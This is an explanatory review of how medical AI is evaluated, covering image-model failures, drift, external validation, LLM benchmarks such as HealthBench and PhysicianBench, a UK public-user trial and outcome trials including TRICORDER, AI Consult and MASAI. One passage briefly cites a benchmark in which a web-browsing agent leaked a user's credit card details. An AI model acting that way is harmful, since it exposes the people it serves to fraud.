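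Later work has not settled how to do this. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check, which compares results by recorded attributes, cannot reveal a subgroup defined by an image property that nobody recorded. Clustering may also miss such a subgroup, according to the paper, because it usually works on the network's internal description of each image. Training pushes a network to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, so that description may no longer include the property that explains the failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that training methods designed to protect the worst-served group typically assume that someone can already identify its members.

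### The person holding the probe

An ultrasound model typically receives a frame chosen by the person doing the scan, and two people scanning the same nodule may choose quite different frames. A test on stored images leaves out the step of choosing a frame.

*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process, from scanning the patient to running the AI. At a hospital in Copenhagen, 20 people each scanned the same five patients, one of whom had thyroid cancer. Eight were final-year medical students, three were junior doctors, and nine were senior doctors who used ultrasound every week. They had ten minutes per patient to examine the nodule, pick the best frame and run S-Detect, a commercial program on the ultrasound machine that classifies a nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

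S-Detect classified nodules in five patients with an average accuracy of 71%, whereas labelling every nodule benign would have scored 80%. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and it identified the cancer in only 15% of scans.

The operator's effect is clearer in the results for single patients than in the average. Each patient was always scanned on the same machine, so little changed between scans except the operator. If the operator had made no difference, S-Detect would have been right about a given patient in every scan or in none. For one patient with a harmless goitre, it was right in 55% of scans.

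The operators' skill didn't explain the variation. Two experts rated the senior doctors' scanning at 4.3 out of 5 and the students' at 2.6, yet S-Detect was right 72% of the time for the senior doctors and 74% for the students. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a real difference, but it gives no reason to think a hospital could solve the problem by letting only experienced staff use the tool. S-Detect's advice also didn't improve the operators' own decisions. It changed 11 biopsy recommendations, seven of them from right to wrong.

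Five patients are too few to estimate how accurate S-Detect is in general, and with a single cancer the 15% could reflect one unusual nodule. The trial is much better evidence that the operator affects the program's results. Retrospective studies can produce very different results. In *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, the program had a sensitivity of 98.4% in the junior doctors' group, and its specificity of 78.4% was well above the doctors' own 52.9%. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, the program analysed the same stored breast images again. One experienced sonographer had taken all the images, and the authors say their design cannot show how results would vary between operators.

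### How drift arises

A test set also covers only one period, so its results can become out of date if patients, equipment or practice change after deployment. Such change is called drift.

When a disease becomes rarer among patients, a model's positive predictive value falls and its predicted risks become too high. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also warn that previously unseen diseases and the visible traces of new treatments can make a list of subgroups obsolete at any time.

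Changes in practice matter most for models that rely on what staff do. The first Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a new prescribing policy could have shifted its scores even if patients' health had not changed. The collapsed-lung model would probably get worse if doctors began treating more patients without a drain, even with no change to the software.

Li and Wang describe an experiment by Assaad and colleagues that tested how a change in equipment affects a model's performance. The researchers imaged the same 100 slides of thyroid cells with a slide scanner and with a smartphone. The model's AUC was 0.978 on the scanner images and 0.895 on the smartphone images. The cells and diagnoses were identical, so the drop came from the images alone.

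This comparison of two cameras shows how much a change of equipment can matter, but not how often deployed tools get worse or how long hospitals take to notice. Changes in performance are harder to measure in a working hospital, because patients, staff and equipment may all change in the same month and the true diagnosis can arrive late or never. Software that flags unusual inputs helps detect large changes. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, it is poor at detecting subtle changes in how staff acquire images, which can degrade performance without setting off an alarm.

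### What testing at another hospital catches

The usual remedy for these problems is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not included in its training data. Using data from several hospitals does not by itself make a test external. Li and Wang describe a model that predicted a cancer mutation from ultrasound, with an AUC of 0.98 in 42 test patients. Its developers had pooled patients from two hospitals before splitting them at random into training and test groups, so neither hospital was new to the model.

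A proper external test is good at exposing anything peculiar to the original site. External tests revealed the COVID-19 shortcuts and showed that the first Epic Sepsis Model performed worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. Toma and Yusupov cite a systematic review of externally validated deep-learning algorithms in radiology, which found that most performed worse on outside data and that many of the drops were clinically meaningful.

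Testing at an outside hospital is much less likely to catch errors that hospitals have in common. The cost-based risk score would have passed at any hospital that also used cost as the label. The test could also miss a shortcut based on chest drains, because other hospitals use drains too. And if the outside hospital sends images that its best sonographer selected, the test will not measure how the AI performs when a student does the scan.

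Test patients can also be unrepresentative in the same way at every centre. A definite thyroid diagnosis often requires surgery, so many datasets contain only nodules that looked worrying enough to remove. Li and Wang cite a protein test that researchers evaluated on 294 nodules at nine centres, all of them nodules that went to surgery. Adding a tenth centre that also included only surgical cases would still leave out patients whose nodules looked harmless enough to watch, and those are the patients a tool is supposed to spare a biopsy.

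#### Whether fairness corrections travel

A correction for unfairness can also fail at a new site. Suppose a model misses more disease in women than in men at one hospital, so the developer lowers the score cut-off for women until sensitivity is the same for both. At another hospital, where different scanners or a different mix of illness change the scores, the gap may return or even reverse.

Toma and Yusupov cite evidence from medical imaging that fairness on one dataset may not carry over to real-world use. A hospital therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness results and needs to compare how the model performs across groups of its own patients. Replacing a bad label may carry over to other hospitals better than adjusting a cut-off, because it corrects what the model predicts and doesn't depend on one hospital's scores. The 84% reduction that Obermeyer and colleagues reported came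 from a national dataset, but it was a reduction in one measure, calculated on past records of commercially insured patients. It doesn't show that sicker patients went on to get more help.

### Would more data solve it?

Developers often hope that a larger and more varied training set will remove these failures. Comparing two models that read echocardiograms, ultrasound videos of the heart, provides a rough test of whether a larger set helps. Both models estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. EchoNet was trained on 7,465 videos from Stanford, and PanEcho on 999,727 from Yale's hospitals, about 134 times as many.

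Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested EchoNet and the larger PanEcho on 4,010 videos from a Boston hospital whose data had not been used to train either model. EchoNet's estimates were off by an average of 6.62 percentage points and PanEcho's by 6.32. PanEcho did better on every measure of agreement, but its average error was only about 5% smaller.

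The two models also made similar errors. Both overestimated the ejection fraction of weak hearts, which could make heart failure look milder than it is. By the paper's regression lines, when the model's estimate and the hospital's measurement averaged 30%, EchoNet's estimate was about nine percentage points above the measurement and PanEcho's about seven. Kabra and colleagues then used clustering to look for groups of videos with unusually large errors. In this case it found such groups, and two were common to both models: scans in which staff had used a contrast agent, and poor-quality views of the heart.

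This was not a controlled experiment. The models have different designs, and only some of PanEcho's training concerned ejection fraction, since it learned to produce 39 outputs. Some of the error may also come from the hospital's own measurements. PanEcho's videos all came from one health system, so the comparison is better evidence about the amount of data than about its variety. Still, the small improvement from so many more videos is a reason to doubt that more data alone will fix the problem.

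There is better evidence for making data more varied, at least when developers know what kind of variety they need. In the thyroid slide experiment, Assaad and colleagues artificially varied the colours of their images, and the AUC on smartphone images rose from 0.895 to 0.960. This recovered most of the lost performance without adding new patients. The COVID-19 models would have benefited from infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals, since more images from the same two sources would only have strengthened the shortcut. The collapsed-lung model's large dataset did not make up for its shortage of patients without drains.

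More data helps least when the label is wrong. The manufacturer of the cost-based score had millions of patients' records, and millions more would have improved the score's cost predictions without fixing the mistake of using cost as the label.

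## Exam scores and benchmarks for medical language models

A sepsis score or an image reader gives one output per patient, which a researcher can compare with the patient's diagnosis. A large language model (LLM) writes text, and two good answers to the same question may be worded very differently. Developers therefore test LLMs on benchmarks. A benchmark's designers have to choose the tasks, define a good answer and decide who marks the answers, and a poor choice on any of these can make a model look safer than it is.

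### Four ways to build a benchmark

MedQA is a set of 61,097 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers four answers. A program checks the model's choices against the answer key, and the score is the percentage that match. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts the best models at about 99%.

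HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. The model writes the next reply, and a grader marks it against a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A group of 262 physicians developed the 48,562 criteria. In an invented example, a man writes that one side of his wife's face has started to droop. Out of 20 possible points, the rubric gives 8 for telling him to call an ambulance at once, and 4 each for asking when the drooping began, explaining that it could be a stroke, and using plain language.

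To build MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks that clinicians do, such as writing progress notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. They then assembled 35 smaller benchmarks that cover every group of tasks on the list. Most of the benchmarks have fixed answers, but 13 require free text, which a jury of three LLMs grades.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can complete clinical tasks inside a patient's record. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question. Working in a copy of a hospital record system, the model has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place the orders and write the note, which takes 27 operations on average. Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all. Software checks whether the right order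 is in the record, with the right drug and dose, while another LLM marks most of the reasoning and the notes. The model completes a task successfully only if it passes every checkpoint.

### The latest scores

The most recent results come from *InclusionMed* (2026), which ran 22 models on five benchmarks in November 2026. One of the benchmarks was HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work.

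| Benchmark | High score | Model | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 96% of questions | o1-preview | December 2025 |
| HealthBench | 60% of points | o3 | December 2025 |
| MedHELM | 0.77 out of 1, averaged over 35 benchmarks | o3-mini | May 2025 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68 out of 100 on diagnosis, 63 on treatment | GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 |
| PhysicianBench | 62% of tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 |

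Models have improved quickly on PhysicianBench. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks. Six months later Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Gemini 4 Argon 59%. *InclusionMed* gave each model one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, so chance could easily explain the differences between these three. GPT-6 Astra, the leader on HealthBench Professional, completed only 46%.

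The strict marking explains part of the failure rate. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 38 tasks but passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints, a figure calculated from *InclusionMed*'s failure rates. A doctor who relied on it would find most of the work done properly, but something wrong or missing in four tasks out of ten. Repeating a task can also change the result. GPT-5.5 succeeded 46% of the time on a single attempt, but Liu and colleagues put its rate of three successes in a row at 28%.

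Some older benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. *InclusionMed* tested eight models, from flagships to lightweight versions, on eight shortlisted benchmarks. On three tests of medical knowledge, at least three models scored 85 or more out of 100. On HealthBench, the standard deviation of the eight scores was at most 4 points. The project dropped all four tests because a hospital choosing between models would learn little from them.

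### Knowledge scores and practice scores

Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixed. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The review concludes that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

That conclusion is probably right, but the size of the gap means very little. The tests used different models and marking methods, and Gong and colleagues themselves have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks. A HealthBench score of 60% means that a model earned 60% of the available rubric points, not that it would treat 60% of patients correctly. The review's sorting of benchmarks is also questionable, because it classes a set of Swedish licensing-exam questions as a test of practice.

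A low score may also just mean that the cases were hard. The lowest score in the practice range comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals. The best model diagnosed 45.8% of them correctly, while practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases. To show that models have medical knowledge but can't apply it in practice, a researcher would have to keep the medical content the same and change only how it is presented to the model.

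### Questions and answers the model already knows

LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text, and exam questions circulate online with their answers. A model that has read a question in training may recall the answer without being able to work it out for a new patient. This is a more direct version of the problem with held-back test data, where the test patients resembled the training patients too closely.

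Benchmark builders try to keep test questions out of training data by keeping them secret or writing new ones. Bedi and colleagues withheld 14 of their datasets partly for this reason. Secrecy doesn't always work. *InclusionMed* includes a private set of 312 diagnostic puzzles, but the cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published them with the diagnoses, so a model could have been trained on the original articles. PhysicianBench has been public since May, so newer models may have been trained on its tasks too, although a rise in scores is not by itself evidence of that.

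A model can also do well on a question it has never seen if the wording resembles that of questions it has. Exam writers tend to describe a disease by its classic signs, and the correct option is the one that usually goes with them. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models performed significantly worse once these familiar patterns were removed from the questions.

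One way to test whether a model is matching descriptions to their usual answers is to replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". A doctor who concludes that the patient has appendicitis and doesn't find it on the list will pick the new option. A model that relies on matching may pick the most plausible disease that remains. The altered question may be harder for people too, so a fall in the model's score is evidence of matching only if the scores of doctors who take both versions fall less.

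Multiple-choice exams also rarely test whether a model declines to answer when it lacks enough information. Gong and colleagues found only three knowledge benchmarks with questions where "insufficient information" was an acceptable answer. On the rest, a model can earn a mark by guessing but not by declining to answer.

### Cases that someone has already tidied

By the time a case appears in an exam question, someone has already done a doctor's work by asking the right questions, leaving out most of what the patient said and putting the rest in medical language. Gong and colleagues cite a comparison in which models' diagnostic accuracy was 82% when they received a written case and 62.7% when they had to get the information by talking with a patient.

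Newer models seem fairly good at finding facts in a record. In *InclusionMed*'s PhysicianBench results, the top ten models had a median failure rate of 5% at checkpoints for retrieving data and 17% at those for carrying out actions such as placing an order. Models are still weak at getting information from people. On HealthBench Professional, seven of those ten did worst on the criteria for gathering and clarifying information. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested both skills together by having models search a record while dealing with doctors who left part of a request unstated and patients who expressed themselves ambiguously. Even the strongest models were far from reliable.

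### Advice that is missing

A multiple-choice exam cannot detect omissions, because the model only has to choose an option. In practice, omissions may be more common than wrong conclusions. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on PhysicianBench and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. In most reasoning failures, the model was on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Both models also sometimes wrote the correct action in the note but never placed the order. A busy doctor could easily miss that, since the note reads correctly.

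Rubrics do penalise omissions, but which omission occurred may not be clear from the total score. In the stroke example, a reply that does everything except recommend an ambulance gets 12 points out of 20, the same as a reply that recommends the ambulance in plain language and does nothing else. Only the first could lead to the woman's death. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a non-medical benchmark that gave a score of zero both to a web-browsing agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

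Rubrics can also encourage overlong replies when every extra point of advice may earn marks. Bedi and colleagues criticise HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse answers. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which reduces the reward for padding but doesn't show whether a reader would find the one urgent sentence in a long reply.

### One model marking another

Physicians don't have time to mark thousands of replies for every new model, so most rubric-based benchmarks use an LLM to grade them. Bedi and colleagues compared a jury of three LLMs with clinicians, using the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the clinicians' average agreement with each other, 0.43. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury was a valid substitute.

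That reading is generous, because the check covered only 56 answers and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians ran from 0.10 to 0.69. On each of the two datasets, a simple formula for comparing texts agreed with the clinicians better than the jury did, though it was a different formula each time. The clinicians' agreement with each other was also low, at 0.43, so matching them is a modest achievement.

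A grader might also score answers from its own family of models too highly. *InclusionMed*'s two reasoning benchmarks both use OpenAI models as graders, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second on them. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the graders, so it marked its own answers. On PhysicianBench, where software checks many of the results, the same two models scored below Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They may instead be better at answering questions than at working in a patient record, and matching a diagnosis to a known answer leaves little room for bias. Marking the same answers again with another company's model would help show whether the graders were biased.

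Humans can still mark answers on a smaller scale. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases drawn at random from a pool of 5,107. Panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

### When members of the public ask the questions

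All of these benchmarks leave out the person who uses the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study that included such users, with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. Because the scenarios were new, no model could have seen them in training.

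The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they based that choice on. The study collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

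| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

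Participants who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

The first three rows of the table show that information was lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, partly because participants told them too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of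 the conditions that participants listed, 39% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

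Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the experiment. They also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Benchmarks with simulated patients, including the one in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, may therefore underestimate how much goes wrong in a real conversation.

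Participants in the study only imagined being ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which search engines handle well, and this may have helped the control group. Better communication would not have fixed everything, because the models working alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average.

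All three models are also old by now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. *InclusionMed*'s scores for the 2026 models don't show whether they would, because none of its five benchmarks is mainly about helping patients or the public. A newer model that asks more questions before giving advice might avoid much of the first loss of information, but showing this would take another trial with real users.

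### Models against physicians

The strongest evidence for the models comes from tests in which they and physicians answer the same written questions. On HealthBench, physicians could improve the replies of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 unaided matched or beat the physicians' own replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the format may suit the models better.

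HealthBench Professional is closer to doctors' work, and models outscored physicians on it too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives a score of 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the product for medical staff. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring product, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. But GPT-5.4's lead over physicians was small when it worked on its own, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same lead with a score of 47.0, which is harder to attribute to OpenAI favouring itself.

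DiagnosisArena has no such connection to OpenAI, and its gap was wider, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 45.8% and physicians 20%. The cases were chosen for difficulty and had already been published, so they may have been in o3-mini's training data, and the result is weak evidence of performance in an ordinary clinic. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which an LLM alone diagnosed cases better than physicians did, with or without its help.

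These results show that recent models can outperform physicians at answering written medical questions when someone else has gathered the facts. The objection that LLMs don't have enough medical knowledge is outdated. But the results don't show that a model can get those facts from a frightened patient, place the right order or give answers people understand. The Bean trial shows how much accuracy can drop at these steps, even when the model can produce the right answer.

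Benchmark results also cast doubt on the idea that a physician will catch the model's mistakes. On the hard cases in DiagnosisArena, a typical physician who overrode o3-mini whenever they disagreed would lower the share of correct diagnoses from 46% to 20%. Her review would help only if she could tell which of the model's answers were wrong, and on these cases she usually doesn't know the right answer herself.

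## Whether accurate AI improves patients' health

A model can be right, and the doctor can know it is right, without any patient becoming healthier. For patients to benefit, someone has to use the tool, and its output has to change a decision. Flagging a nodule that the endocrinologist already planned to biopsy adds nothing. The treatment that follows has to work, and work better than it would have a few months later. The tool also must not find so many harmless abnormalities that needless treatment cancels out the gain.

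The first three steps multiply. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that their doctors would otherwise miss, and take some invented figures. Doctors use the tool on 30% of these patients, it flags 90% of those, the flag changes the doctor's decision half the time, and the new treatment helps one patient in five. The number of patients helped is

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 27

A model with perfect sensitivity would help 30 patients. The model with a sensitivity of 0.9 would help 54 if doctors used it twice as often, although that would also double the harm from false alarms. An accuracy test measures the model's sensitivity but not how often doctors use it.

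Researchers can measure a tool's effect at any of these steps. A patient outcome is something that matters directly to the patient, such as a stroke, a stay in hospital or death. A surrogate outcome is a stand-in that is quicker or easier to measure, such as the number of polyps a doctor finds. Surrogates make trials much cheaper, but a tool can improve a surrogate without improving the patient outcome it stands in for.

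### What studies usually measure

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most (88) were about interpreting scans and other tests, and accuracy was the most common main measure in that group. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four used patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis and complications of surgery.

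About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, but each study chose its own outcome, and saving time or pleasing users also counted as positive. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the figure as an estimate of effectiveness. They also point out that finding more disease may not help patients if a hospital's staffing, referral rules and access to treatment stay the same.

Regulators rarely require evidence that AI improves patients' health. Almost all the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, which requires no new clinical trial, so a hospital can't infer from an authorisation that patients will do better.

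### When doctors stop using the tool

An AI stethoscope tested in UK general practice shows how much can depend on the first step. A doctor holds it to the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms with regulatory approval then report whether the patient seems to have a weakly pumping heart, valve disease or atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke).

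Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscope and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together, the practices had 1.55 million registered patients. The researchers had agreed to judge the trial by its primary endpoint, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses. A co-primary endpoint was whether doctors made those diagnoses in the community or only after an emergency hospital admission.

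Neither changed significantly. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the AI practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.86 to 1.02. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* also reports no significant rise in atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

Doctors had barely used the device, recording 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or were using it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker explained in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added steps to a consultation and didn't connect well with the practices'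 record systems.

At a conference in August 2025, the researchers first presented a much more favourable result, from a different analysis that compared patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley objects in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and the result depends on how well they matched the two groups. Doctors may also have used the device because they already suspected heart disease, and matching patients on recorded facts cannot fully correct for that.

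Kelshiker and his colleagues blame low use for the overall result, but a rough calculation suggests that low use can't fully explain it. The AI practices recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure, about 1.9 per 1,000 patients. If the examined patients had only that average risk, about 24 of them would have received the diagnosis anyway, and multiplying by 2.33 adds 32 cases, a rise of 2% to 3% that is too small for the trial to detect. But the device was meant for people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. If they had five times the average risk, the device should have added about 160 cases, a 12% rise, which the confidence interval excludes. So either doctors examined people with little more than average risk, or the device found far fewer extra cases than the factor of 2.33 implies. The second seems more likely, since a comment on StatsChat quotes the paper as saying that the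 examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure.

Even a clear rise in diagnoses would have been a surrogate outcome. The British Heart Foundation says a blood test or heart scan later showed that two-thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it.

### Better records, similar recovery

AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran inside the patient record system at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, so clinicians didn't have to remember to use it. Clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of the country's primary care, typed their notes as usual. The model checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

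In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and had 51 work without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the tool.

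Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the difference, probably because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. If the AI group had more patients from clinics where treatment often fails, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

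The records improved more clearly. The doctors on the panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. This is good evidence that the notes improved but weaker evidence that care did, since officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record. For specific decisions, the researchers found no significant difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, or referred malnourished children.

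Part of the explanation may be that officers often didn't follow the advice. A red signal meant that the model had flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The panel reviewed 1,000 red signals and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. So a tool can give good, timely advice and still change much less than you'd expect from its accuracy.

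The clinics had reason to expect more, because an earlier quality-improvement study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others fail to recover for reasons a better prescription can't fix. Agweyu and colleagues also note that the network already audited its clinicians regularly, which left less room for improvement than a poorer clinic might have.

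### Fewer missed breast cancers

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

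AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the first results showed 29% more cancers detected, no increase in false positives, and 44% less reading work. Finding more cancers is a surrogate outcome, though, because some of them might never have caused harm.

The primary endpoint, interval cancer, was closer to what patients care about. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that are found before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the rates for 105,934 randomised women, of whom they excluded 19. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

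The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. They decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AusDoc's headline and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both present a 12% reduction as a finding, but based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce.

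Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 65 more cancers in total. Some of these would have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman, and any such cancers also raise the measured sensitivity.

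It is somewhat reassuring that the gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though the researchers report that comparison only descriptively. The next screening round would be more informative, because if the software really found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer of them in the AI group.

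The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain that the MASAI trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not assess long-term outcomes, so it is not yet known whether fewer women will die. But radiologists are scarce, and MASAI supports AI-assisted screening because it does about as well with 44% less reading, even if the number of interval cancers turns out to be the same.

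### More polyps, and perhaps fewer bowel cancers

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, though most never do. AI tools draw a box around suspected polyps on the live video. Trials usually judge these tools by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

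AI tools help doctors find adenomas in more patients. *Screening and Surveillance of Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients when they used AI and 35.9% when they didn't. The benefit to patients depends on which additional adenomas the tools help them find.

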